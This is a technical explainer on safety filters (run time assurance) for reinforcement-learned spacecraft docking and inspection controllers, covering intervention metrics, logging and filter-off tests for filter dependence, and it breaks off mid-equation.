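# What safety-filter interventions show about the quality of a learned spacecraft controller

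## How a safety filter works with a learned spacecraft controller

A learned spacecraft controller is software, usually a neural network, that maps measurements such as position and velocity to commands for the thrusters or reaction wheels. It learns this mapping through training, and nobody can check every command it might issue. A common precaution is to place a much simpler program, called a safety filter, between the controller and the spacecraft. The filter checks each command against a set of safety rules, passes on safe commands and changes the others. Aerospace engineers usually call this arrangement run time assurance.

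A safety filter works in the same way whether the original commands come from a pilot, a conventional autopilot or a neural network. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the source of these commands the primary controller, and opens with a case in which that source was a pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up.

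### Reinforcement learning and the two tasks

Researchers usually train this sort of spacecraft controller with reinforcement learning, which is essentially trial and error in a simulator. At each timestep, the policy (the learned controller) receives an observation and outputs an action. The simulator moves the spacecraft accordingly and returns a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's network to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one run from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit. The network's initial weights and the actions it tries involve chance, so researchers set a random seed to make the training run repeatable. Different seeds can produce quite different policies from the same training setup. Two common algorithms in this literature are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which updates the policy from actions that the current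 policy chose, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which can also reuse stored experience from earlier in training.

Some controllers learn without rewards. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a network that learns by copying a slower expert controller. Its output also passes through a safety filter.

Most of the spacecraft evidence comes from two simulated tasks in which an active spacecraft, the deputy, moves around a passive one, the chief. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) used docking. The deputy starts at rest 100 to 150 m from the chief and succeeds if it comes within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s, while arriving faster counts as a crash. The reward is 1 for docking and −1 for crashing, drifting beyond 200 m or running out of time. Smaller rewards along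 the way encourage the deputy to close the distance.

The other task is inspection. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2025) describes a version in which the chief is a sphere with 99 points on its surface. A point counts as inspected once it is both in the deputy's view and lit by the Sun. The policy chooses a thrust along each axis every 10 seconds. It earns a reward of 0.1 for each new point inspected, and loses some reward for using fuel and 1 for a collision. An episode ends when the deputy has inspected all 99 points, comes within 15 m of the chief, or strays beyond 800 m, or after about 3.4 hours. A policy can therefore fail by flying dangerously or by flying safely but inspecting too few points.

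The simulators move the deputy according to the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations. These approximate the motion of one spacecraft relative to another when the chief is in a circular orbit and the distance between the two is tiny compared with their distance from Earth. With *x* pointing away from Earth, *y* along the chief's direction of travel and *z* perpendicular to both, they read:

$$\ddot{x} = 3n^2x + 2n\dot{y} + F_x/m, \quad \ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + F_y/m, \quad \ddot{z} = -n^2z + F_z/m$$

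Here *F* is thrust, *m* is the deputy's mass (12 kg in these studies) and *n* is the mean motion, the rate at which the chief orbits the Earth. The studies use *n* = 0.001027 radians per second throughout, which gives an orbit of about 102 minutes. The terms in *n* are small but always apply, so a deputy that stops thrusting generally drifts along a curve. For certain combinations of position and velocity, that curve closes into an ellipse around the chief. The deputy can stay there without burning fuel, which makes the ellipse a convenient place to park.

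### One command through the loop

At each timestep, the policy receives an observation and outputs a proposed action, such as a push of 1 newton toward the chief. The filter uses the spacecraft's current state to check whether this action complies with the safety rules. If it does, the executed action (the command the spacecraft receives) is the same as the proposed one. If not, the filter sends a different command. The spacecraft moves, the sensors measure its new state, and the loop repeats.

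An intervention is a timestep at which the filter makes the executed action differ from the proposed one. The intervention rate is the share of such timesteps, measured with the filter on, and the correction size is the distance between the two actions. The control loop already computes both actions, so recording them adds very little overhead. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons, et al., 2025) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory program in which the operator's display also shows the network's recent desired actions and the safe actions that the spacecraft took. The operator can override both with scripted commands.

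### Which states count as safe

The designer of a filter starts with constraints on the state, such as "stay at least 10 m from the chief". The designer can write each constraint as a function that is zero or positive when the spacecraft complies. The states that satisfy every constraint make up the allowable set.

A vehicle can be in the allowable set and still be unable to avoid leaving it. Hobbs, Mote and their coauthors give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The filter therefore has to act before the constraint is violated, by keeping the vehicle in a smaller region called the safe set. This set must be control invariant, which means that from every state inside it, commands within the actuators' limits can keep the vehicle inside at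 all later times. For a vehicle with maximum deceleration *a* at distance *d* from an obstacle, the largest such set limits the approach speed to √(2*ad*), the speed from which full braking just stops the vehicle in time.

The constraint that matters most in the docking studies is a speed limit that tightens as the deputy gets closer:

$$\text{allowed speed} = 0.2\ \text{m/s} + 2n \times \text{distance}$$

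With *n* = 0.001027 rad/s, this allows about 0.41 m/s at 100 m and 0.24 m/s at 20 m. The limit falls as the deputy moves inward, so the deputy must be able to slow down at least as fast as the limit drops. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, proved that the limit is control invariant if the thrusters are strong enough. With the values in Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, the worst case requires an acceleration of about 0.008 m/s², well below the 0.083 m/s² that a 1 N thruster gives a 12 kg deputy. The allowable set and the safe set are therefore the same for this constraint.

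The speed limit is far stricter than collision avoidance alone would require. The collision constraint in the same inspection study, which requires only that the deputy can still brake in time, allows a closing speed of roughly 3.7 m/s at 100 m. A deputy approaching at 0.5 m/s from that distance breaks the speed limit but could still easily avoid a crash. Designers also choose the slope of the limit. The 2021 docking comparison used 4*n*, which allows 0.61 m/s at 100 m, and *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) used 7.5*n*, which allows 0.97 m/s. The same approach could therefore trigger an intervention in one study and not in another, and filters also differ in other ways that affect how often they intervene.

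### Replacing a command or adjusting it

Suppose the deputy is 100 m ahead of the chief along the orbit and closing at 0.40 m/s, just under the limit of 0.4054 m/s. The policy outputs a full 1 N push toward the chief.

A switching filter, also called a simplex filter, predicts the state one timestep ahead under the proposed action:

$$u_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if the predicted state lies in the safe set} \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

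One second of full thrust would bring the deputy to about 0.48 m/s, over the limit, so the filter discards the proposal and hands control to a backup controller. If the backup brakes at full thrust, it applies 1 N in the opposite direction, and the correction size is 2 N.

Some switching filters are latched, which means the backup controller keeps control until the spacecraft meets a release condition. The 2023 inspection study used a latched filter to enforce a fuel limit. Before the deputy exceeds the limit, the filter switches to a backup controller that steers the deputy onto one of the parking ellipses. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the policy's proposed actions are safe again.

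An optimizing filter, or active set invariance filter, looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one. It does so by solving a small quadratic program (a minimization with a squared objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve quickly) at every timestep:

$$u_{\text{executed}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

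The inequality is the barrier condition, and there is one for each safety constraint. The function *h* measures the margin to the edge of the safe set, and is positive inside the set and zero on the edge. The state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f*(*x*) is the natural drift and *g*(*x*)*u* is the effect of the command, so the first term of the inequality is the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks. The function α is strictly increasing and equals zero at zero, so the margin cannot shrink on the edge. Further inside, the margin can shrink at a rate limited by α, so the filter slows the deputy as it approaches the edge instead of braking abruptly when it gets there.

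In the example, the deputy's margin *h* is 0.0054 m/s. Let α(*h*) be half of *h* per second, so that the margin may shrink by up to 0.0027 m/s each second. The speed limit falls as the deputy nears the chief, which alone shrinks the margin by 0.0008 m/s each second. The deputy can therefore accelerate toward the chief at up to 0.0019 m/s², which takes a force of about 0.023 N for a 12 kg spacecraft. The filter executes 0.023 N instead of the proposed 1 N, a correction of 0.98 N. This is about half the correction that the hard-braking backup made to the same proposal. The backup brakes, whereas the optimizing filter still lets the deputy accelerate very slightly toward the chief.

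Researchers are also using this second kind of filter for other spacecraft tasks. The one in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) selects the torque nearest to the policy's that stays within the actuator limits and keeps the spacecraft from pointing into a forbidden zone. When a filter enforces many constraints, they can conflict and leave the quadratic program with no solution. The 2024 inspection study, which constrained temperature and battery charge as well as motion, handled this by adding slack variables, extra terms that let the filter violate designated constraints but penalize it for doing so.

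Every filter also needs a way to tell whether a state is safe. Explicit monitoring uses a formula for the safe set that engineers worked out beforehand, like the speed limit above. Implicit monitoring instead simulates the backup controller from the current state and checks that the resulting path obeys every constraint. Stricter versions also check that the path ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a parking ellipse. Combining the two kinds of monitoring with the two kinds of intervention gives four types of filter.

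| | Switching | Optimizing |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | Executes the backup action if the next state would fall outside the formula's safe set | Executes the closest action that satisfies barrier conditions built from the formula |
| **Implicit** | Executes the backup action if the simulated backup path from the next state breaks a constraint | Executes the closest action that satisfies barrier conditions along the simulated backup path |

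Explicit filters need little onboard computing, but they require a formula for the safe set, which is hard to find for a complicated system and may exclude safe states. Implicit filters don't need this formula, but they must run a simulation at every step, and their predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach. The F-16 system is an implicit switching filter. In all four types, the decision to intervene is usually all-or-nothing, and *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that researchers have put much more work into the safe action than into the rule for when to apply it.

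### What the filter guarantees, and for whom

If the safe set is control invariant and the model of the spacecraft is accurate, a correctly built filter keeps the vehicle safe whatever the primary controller does. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs tested their filter with an aggressive conventional controller that they had designed to violate the constraints and that could not inspect anything. The filter enforced every constraint throughout the simulation.

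Hobbs, Mote and their coauthors warn, however, that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model. Even in a simulator, a filter can run out of safe options. In 2,000 simulations of five deputies around one chief, a single central filter satisfied all constraints every time, but separate filters on each deputy did so in only 90.95% of cases. All the failures came from one rule about pointing sensors near the Sun, which could impose conflicting requirements on several deputies at once. Without that rule, the separate filters succeeded in every case.

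Hobbs and colleagues write in their tutorial that run time assurance is meant to increase confidence in safety, but does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller. If a policy constantly relies on its filter, the spacecraft has no backup when the filter's model is wrong or its constraints conflict. Someone therefore has to evaluate the policy separately. A safe flight record with the filter on is poor evidence of the policy's quality, because a controller designed to misbehave can achieve the same record.

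At every timestep, the filter compares the action the policy proposed with what the safety rules allow, and it can log each mismatch and its size. This log gives an evaluator further evidence about the policy.

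## Recording interventions: what to count and how to measure size

*Who Earns the Safety?* (2026), a study of learned controllers for buildings, points out that a policy can earn a high reward even when the filter keeps correcting its unsafe actions. An evaluator therefore needs a record of the interventions as well as the reward. There are several reasonable ways to count interventions and measure their size, and they can rank two policies in opposite orders.

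### The intervention rate

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, give a formal definition of the intervention rate. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

$$\text{IR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\big(\pi(x) \notin U_{\text{safe}}(x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here π(*x*) is the action that the policy proposes in state *x*, and *U*<sub>safe</sub>(*x*) is the set of actions that the filter accepts as safe in that state. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the proposal is outside this set and 0 otherwise. Averaging the indicator over *d*, the distribution of states that the vehicle visits with the filter on, gives the expected share of visited states in which the policy proposes an unsafe action. An evaluator can estimate this share from a log by dividing the number of timesteps with an unsafe proposal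 by the total number of timesteps. The average excludes states that the filter keeps the vehicle from reaching.

The formula counts unsafe proposals, not changed actions. The two counts are equal for the filter that Stolz and colleagues used, because it changes an action only when the action is unsafe. They can be very different with a latched switching filter. Suppose a policy makes one unsafe proposal in a 1,000-step episode, and the backup controller then keeps control for 200 steps while the policy's later proposals are all safe. Unsafe proposals make up 0.1% of the steps, and changed actions make up 20%. Both counts are worth logging.

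### Counting by episode

Many studies report the average number of interventions per episode instead of the percentage of steps with an intervention. The average is easy to misread when episodes differ in length. Fifty interventions affect 17% of the steps in a 300-step episode but less than 6% in a 900-step one.

In docking experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, some groups of PPO and SAC policies had similar intervention counts but very different intervention rates, because their episodes differed in length. Episodes could last up to 1,000 steps but often ended much sooner. In two-dimensional docking with an explicit optimizing filter, one PPO group averaged 288 interventions per episode over 327 steps, a rate of 88%, while one SAC group averaged 280 over 969 steps, a rate of 29%. In three-dimensional docking, another PPO group averaged 196 interventions, slightly fewer than a SAC group's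 204. But the PPO episodes also averaged 196 steps, so the filter intervened at every step, compared with 22% of steps for the SAC group.

The intervention rate depends on how the evaluator combines episodes. If one episode has 150 interventions in 300 steps and another has 90 in 900, their rates are 50% and 10%, which average 30%. The pooled rate is 240 out of 1,200, or 20%. Pooling matches the formula above because it gives every visited state equal weight. Averaging by episode makes more sense if each episode represents one mission and all missions matter equally.

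The share of episodes with at least one intervention is most useful when interventions are rare. One group of policies in the docking study averaged 0.001 interventions per episode over 1,000 test episodes, which is a single intervention. An average of 0.05, however, could mean that 50 episodes had one intervention each (a share of 5%) or that one episode had all 50 (a share of 0.1%). When interventions are common, the share is close to 100% for every policy and no longer helps to compare them.

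An evaluator can also measure unbroken runs of interventions. A run of one step is a brief correction, while in a run of 50 steps the filter changed the policy's action 50 times in a row. The number of runs and the length of the longest one roughly show how the interventions were spread over time.

### Correction size

In symbols, the correction size at timestep *k* is:

$$c_k = \|u_{\text{proposed},k} - u_{\text{executed},k}\|$$

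Correction size can be averaged over interventions or over all timesteps. The mean over interventions describes how large a typical correction was. The mean over all timesteps equals that value multiplied by the intervention rate, so a mean of 0.05 N over all timesteps could come from constant small corrections or from rare complete overrides.

Published tables do not always make clear which average they use. For the docking policies with one intervention in 1,000 episodes, Hamilton and colleagues list an average correction of 0.0008 N. This average must include the 999 episodes without an intervention as zeros, so the one real correction was about 0.8 N, a thousand times larger than the listed average.

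Other studies combine frequency and size in one number. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) uses the square root of the sum of squared corrections. This measure gives large corrections extra weight and tends to grow with the length of the test. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) reports that a filter looking further ahead cut mean intervention effort by about 50% across 100 collision-avoidance tests. On its own, a figure like this could reflect fewer corrections, smaller ones, or both.

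For an optimizing filter, which executes the closest safe action, it makes sense to treat correction size as a measure of how unsafe the proposed action was. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) interpret it this way in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They criticize a fixed penalty per intervention because it ignores how unsafe the action was, and a penalty based on the squared correction size gave the best results in their training experiments. With a switching filter, the correction size is the distance to whatever the backup controller commands, so a barely unsafe proposal can produce a correction of 2 N.

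### Scaling by the actuator limits

A correction of 0.5 N is half of what a 1 N thruster can deliver but only 5% of what a 10 N thruster can. Dividing each correction by the actuator limit makes corrections comparable across thrusters. This scaling also matters within a single spacecraft that controls both position and orientation. In the 2024 inspection study by Dunlap and colleagues, the limits were 1 N of thrust and 0.001 newton-meters of torque per axis. Without scaling, a complete reversal of torque adds only 0.002 to the correction, less than a 0.01 N change in thrust. After scaling, the reversal counts as 2 and the thrust change as 0.01.

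The evaluator should also check that the proposed action is within the actuator limits before the filter receives it. In the docking study, thrust could range from −1 to 1 on each of three axes, so two valid commands can be at most about 3.5 apart. Yet one group of PPO policies had an average correction of 19.5, so some recorded actions must have been far outside the valid range. These were probably the proposed actions, because the PPO networks had unbounded outputs. The SAC networks had bounded outputs, and their average correction in the matching experiment was 0.45.

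Actuator limits can also distort the intervention count. An optimizing filter that enforces them will cut a proposal of 5 N to a 1 N limit even when the spacecraft is far from danger, and a simple log will record this as an intervention. The PPO group with interventions at every step had an average correction of 18.4, so some of those interventions may have only enforced actuator limits. Clipping the proposal to the limits before filtering keeps such corrections out of the count.

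### Choosing a tolerance

An optimizing filter solves its quadratic program numerically, so the executed action can differ from a safe proposal by, say, a millionth of a newton. If the evaluator counted every difference as an intervention, the log could show one at almost every timestep. The evaluator should therefore count only corrections above a tolerance, set well above the solver's error and well below the smallest correction that would matter to the mission.

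Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues (2023) counted a correction if it was at least 10% of the executed action. That works less well for a spacecraft, which coasts with almost no thrust for much of its flight. If the filter reduces a proposed thrust of 0.0002 N to 0.0001 N, the correction is 100% of the executed action, although the change is negligible. A threshold set as a fixed share of the actuator limit, such as 1%, avoids this problem. Reporting the intervention rate at two or three thresholds also shows how many of the interventions were tiny.

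### Chattering

Chattering is rapid switching between intervening and not intervening. It typically happens when a policy steers toward a safety boundary, the filter pushes the vehicle back, and the policy immediately steers toward the boundary again. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) gives the example of a robot following a target inside an obstacle. Keeping the hand outside left a tracking error, which encouraged the policy to reach forward again, and the result was violent oscillation. Chattering wears out hardware. It can also undermine the filter's guarantee, because the filter's model may be inaccurate when commands change so rapidly.

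The simplest measure is the number of times that interventions start or stop per 1,000 timesteps. Two published measures use the executed commands instead:

$$\text{total variation} = \sum_k \|u_k - u_{k-1}\|, \qquad \text{rate-of-change norm} = \sqrt{\sum_k \left\|\frac{u_k - u_{k-1}}{\Delta t}\right\|^2}$$

Both measures add up the changes from one command to the next, but the rate-of-change norm gives large jumps more weight. Both also tend to grow with the length of the test, so they are only comparable between tests with the same length and timestep Δ*t*.

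A filter can chatter less and still intervene more often. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a small drone with the same controller and several versions of a filter. One minimized only the next correction, while another minimized corrections over the next ten steps. The ten-step version reduced the rate-of-change norm from 30.3 to 6.2 but raised the number of corrections from 76 to 194 out of 497 steps. It intervened earlier and more gently, and its largest correction fell from 0.46 to 0.30 m (the drone's commands were target positions, so corrections are in meters).

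A filter can also have a low chattering score and fail completely. In simulations with noisy sensors, *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) reports a total variation of about 2,178 for a filter that stayed safe in all 50 runs, and zero for another design that was not safe in any run.

Rapid changes in the command can also come from the controller itself. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used quadrotors to imitate an inspecting spacecraft. When their policy received noisy position measurements, its thrust chattered considerably even though the spacecraft safety filter was off. An evaluator should therefore calculate total variation for both the proposed and the executed commands.

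### When the policy and filter run at different rates

So far, each timestep has had one proposal and one executed action. In the 2024 inspection simulator, however, the policy chose an action every 10 seconds and the filter ran every second. In the nine seconds between policy updates, the simulator used the last safe command as the proposal, so the proposals logged in those seconds are not new actions from the policy.

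In the earlier example of a deputy 100 m from the chief, the policy asks for 1 N and the optimizing filter allows about 0.023 N. One second later, the proposal in the log is no longer 1 N but 0.023 N. The deputy is now closer to the speed limit, so the filter reduces the thrust again. The first four seconds look like this, with negative thrust meaning braking:

| Second | Proposal in the log (N) | Executed action (N) | Correction in the log (N) | Distance from the policy's 1 N request (N) |
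|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.023 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.006 | −0.002 | 0.008 | 1.002 |
| 3 | −0.002 | −0.006 | 0.004 | 1.006 |

The logged corrections roughly halve each second from then on. With a tolerance of 0.01 N, the log contains two interventions in ten seconds, a rate of 20%, and the average correction over the ten seconds is 0.10 N. If corrections are measured against the policy's original output, the filter intervened in all ten seconds, with an average correction of 1.00 N. The policy's output and the filter's differed by about 1 N throughout, but the log makes the difference look brief.

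Recording only the moments when the policy acts can miss interventions. If the policy acts every 10 seconds and the filter has to reduce a proposal six seconds after it was made, the log won't show the reduction. It is safer to log every filter step, keep the policy's last real proposal alongside the stand-in, and mark the steps where the policy made a new decision.

Update rates also affect comparisons between tests. In the quadrotor experiments, the policy and filter ran 2.5 to 5 times per second, although training used one action every 10 seconds. A one-minute disagreement would cover 6 steps at the training rate and 150 to 300 steps in the laboratory. Reporting the length of each disagreement in seconds avoids this difference.

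### Two policies with the same intervention rate

Suppose two policies each fly one episode of 1,000 steps, with one step per second and a thruster limit of 1 N. The filter intervenes on 50 steps in each episode. It corrects policy A's thrust command by 0.01 N on isolated steps, and policy B's by 1 N on consecutive steps. Assume that all corrections are along one axis and that none occur at the very start or end.

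| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intervention rate | 5% | 5% |
| Interventions per episode | 50 | 50 |
| Share of episodes with an intervention | 100% | 100% |
| Interventions larger than 0.02 N | 0 | 50 |
| Number of unbroken runs | 50 | 1 |
| Longest run | 1 s | 50 s |
| Mean correction over interventions | 0.01 N | 1 N |
| Mean correction over all steps | 0.0005 N | 0.05 N |
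| Mean correction over interventions, as a share of the thruster limit | 1% | 100% |
| Square root of the sum of squared corrections | 0.07 N | 7.07 N |
| Starts and stops | 100 | 2 |
| Total variation caused by the corrections | 1 N | 2 N |

The first three measures do not distinguish the policies, but correction size differs by a factor of 100. The corrections to policy A could change a 12 kg deputy's speed by at most 0.04 m/s in total. If the corrections to policy B all pointed the same way, they would change the deputy's speed by about 4.2 m/s, which is ten times the speed limit at 100 m. Policy B commanded something very different from what the filter allowed, so an evaluator should look at those 50 seconds first.

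The chattering measures rank policies A and B differently. Policy A has 50 times as many starts and stops, but policy B has the higher total variation because its two jumps are so large. The number of starts and stops is more relevant for a valve that wears each time it opens, while total variation is better for detecting large swings in thrust.

### What to log

Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, describe a standard interface for safety filters, made up of the state, the desired action and the safe action. A log of these three items is a good start, but the measures above require more. For every filter step, a usable log contains:

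- the time, the episode, and whether the policy has just made a new decision
- the state that the filter used, and an independent measurement of the true state if there is one
- the policy's raw output, the proposal after clipping to the actuator limits, and any stand-in proposal
- the executed action
- whether the proposal was unsafe, and whether the filter changed it
- the margin to each constraint, and which constraints were active
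- any slack that the filter used, and whether its solver found a solution
- which filter acted, if there are several

The log should also state why each episode ended and list the tolerance, actuator limits and filter settings.

Some systems have several filters in a row. The quadrotors had one filter for the spacecraft rules and another that kept them from hitting each other or the laboratory walls. In one test the spacecraft filter was off, and the laboratory filter intervened near a wall. That intervention has no equivalent in orbit, so an evaluator would need to leave it out of the count.

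A constraint is active when it limits the action the filter can choose. In an optimizing filter, this means the barrier condition holds with equality at the solution, and several constraints can be active at once. For a switching filter, the log can record which constraint the predicted state or path would have broken.

Recording the active constraint matters because constraints differ in importance. In the 2024 inspection study, policies trained and tested without a filter broke at least one constraint in 4.7% of timesteps on average. They broke the speed limit in 4.2%, but the minimum distance from the chief in only 0.14%. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that operators might accept some speed-limit violations. If a log does not name the active constraint, an approach that is slightly too fast looks the same as one about to end in a collision.

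## Testing the controller with the filter switched off

Good results with the filter on can conceal a poor policy, a problem called masking. An intervention log gives only indirect evidence of masking, because it doesn't show where the policy's unsafe proposals would have taken the spacecraft. The most direct check is a filter-off test, which runs the trained policy in simulation without the filter and compares the results with those of filtered runs.

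### The 2022 docking study

The main spacecraft evidence is the 2022 docking study by Hamilton and colleagues. They trained 880 policies in 88 configurations, with ten random seeds for each. Eighty configurations were for docking and combined two versions of the task (in two and three dimensions), four types of filter, two algorithms (PPO and SAC) and five ways of training. The other eight were for a simpler task, balancing a pendulum. After training, the researchers ran each final policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off, for a total of 1,000 episodes per configuration in each condition.

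The five ways of training were:

1. no filter and no safety penalty
2. no filter, but a penalty whenever the policy broke a safety constraint (at least 0.1 per timestep in docking)
3. a filter and no penalty
4. a filter and a small penalty for each intervention (0.001 in docking)
5. a filter and corrected training data, which recorded the executed action as if the policy had chosen it

The table gives the results for PPO policies in two-dimensional docking with an implicit switching filter. Success is the share of episodes that ended in docking. The last two columns are averages per episode.

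| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Interventions, filter on | Violations, filter off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 191 | 144 |
| No filter, violation penalty | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Filter, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 137 | 148 |
| Filter, intervention penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 | 108 | 148 |
| Filter, corrected data | 0.02 | 0.00 | 456 | 90 |

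The policies in the second and third rows look equally good with the filter on. With it off, the second-row policies still docked in 93% of episodes, while the success rate of the third-row policies fell from 92% to 34%. The third-row policies also broke a speed limit on 148 of the 176 steps in an average unfiltered episode.

The gap was even larger with an explicit optimizing filter. Policies trained with this filter and without a penalty docked in 96% of episodes with the filter on and 23% with it off. This group's log showed 288 interventions in 327 steps, which was already a strong warning. The average return barely changed, at −18.8 with the filter and −18.5 without it. Penalties for speeding seem to dominate the return in this group, so it is a poor guide to whether the deputy docked.

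Success rates can also mislead, by hiding how much a policy relies on the filter. Another group trained policies with an explicit switching filter and no penalty. These policies docked in 85% of episodes with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke a speed limit on 155 of 230 steps on average, and presumably slowed down only just in time to dock.

In three-dimensional docking, policies trained with an implicit switching filter and an intervention penalty docked about as often with the filter off (92% of episodes) as with it on (89%).

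The test can also show that failures come from the filter rather than the policy. One group of policies, trained with a violation penalty but no filter, docked in 80% of unfiltered episodes in three dimensions. When the researchers added an implicit optimizing filter, it intervened at every step and success fell to 3%. An evaluator who saw only the filtered runs would have blamed the policies for failures the filter caused.

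### Why policies become dependent only "sometimes"

Hamilton and colleagues call a policy dependent if it needs the filter to behave safely and succeed at its task. They test for this by looking for a significant drop in return and success when the filter is off. They conclude that policies "sometimes" learn to depend on a filter. They write that training with a filter always carries this risk, but the random seed determines which policies become dependent. They found dependence less likely with an intervention penalty, although the penalty did not prevent it in the two-dimensional group in the table.

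The pendulum results fit this answer. Most PPO policies performed equally well with and without the filter. The exception was the group trained on corrected data, whose average return fell from 851 with the filter to 307 without it. Its unfiltered episodes averaged 65 steps instead of the full 200 because an episode ended as soon as the pendulum tipped too far.

The claim about seeds is plausible, but the published averages are weak evidence for it. The researchers point to the larger standard deviations in the dependent groups. For pass-or-fail results, however, the standard deviation depends only on the success rate *p*:

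$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

A success rate of 0.341 gives a standard deviation of 0.474, exactly the value in the study. The standard deviation would be the same if all ten policies docked in about a third of their episodes, or if three policies always docked, a fourth docked 41 times out of 100 and the other six never did. In the second case, an engineer could pick one of the three policies that always docked. Telling the two cases apart requires separate results for each seed.

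The policies trained without a filter or a penalty give better evidence for the role of chance. The study has four groups of these policies in two-dimensional docking, one for comparison with each type of filter, and their training setups appear to be identical. When tested without a filter, the groups had success rates of 47%, 37%, 27% and 20%. These differences are probably due to chance, even though each figure is an average over ten seeds.

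A large drop in success without the filter means that a policy needs the filter, but it doesn't prove that training with the filter created the need. The researchers write that dependence can form only when a policy trains with a filter, yet the policies in the first group in the table trained without one and still docked in 73% of episodes with a filter and 27% without. To find the cause, an evaluator has to compare the policy with others trained in the same way but without a filter.

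The study also reports that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. The docking results are a poor test of this, because the SAC policies rarely docked under any conditions. In two dimensions, no SAC group succeeded in more than 6% of episodes, so switching off the filter could lower their success rates only slightly.

### Filter-off results since 2022

Some later spacecraft studies omit this comparison. For example, the 2024 inspection study by Dunlap and colleagues tested each policy only in its training configuration. Recent work on other robots examines this question.

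*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) simulated three robots crossing an area with four obstacles. Each command set a robot's acceleration, much as thrust does for a spacecraft. With the filter off, SAC policies that had trained with it reached every goal but had collisions in 98.3% of episodes. The docking policies, by contrast, mostly lost the ability to finish their task without their filter.

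A policy can learn from a filter without needing it afterward. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines filtering during training with rewards for safer actions, and a humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. Gadipudi and colleagues found that their version of this method worked well for a single robot, but with several robots that controlled their acceleration, 23% to 67% of episodes had collisions. They then trained the policy to imitate the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision states, which filtered training rarely reaches. In the test with three robots and four obstacles, the resulting policies ran without a filter and had no collisions, although they reached only 93% of their goals.

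### The objection that the filter will always be there

If a spacecraft will always fly with its filter, the policy's behavior without it may not matter. The docking results lend this objection some support. The policies that depended on their filter, having trained with an explicit optimizing filter and no penalty, docked in 96% of episodes with the filter on, in an average of 327 steps. In the same set of experiments, the policies that trained without a filter but with a violation penalty docked in 69% of unfiltered episodes, which averaged 771 steps.

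There is also a theoretical case for the objection. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that training with a sufficiently permissive filter need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach, provided that the same filter stays on in operation. A permissive filter is one that changes few actions beyond those that would lead to a violation. The theorem assumes the ideal case, a "perfect" filter. Let *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) be the set of actions that are certain to keep the vehicle inside the largest possible safe set from state *s*, and let φ(*s*, *a*) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes *a*. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

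$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every proposal } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ whenever } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The first condition means that the filter always executes a safe action, and the second means that it never changes an action that is already safe.

The core of the proof compares two problems. In one, the policy can propose anything and the filter decides what to execute. In the other, there is no filter and the policy can choose only safe actions. The highest return achievable from a state, *V*(*s*), satisfies one of these equations:

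$$\text{with the filter:} \quad V(s) = \sup_{a \in A} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\}$$

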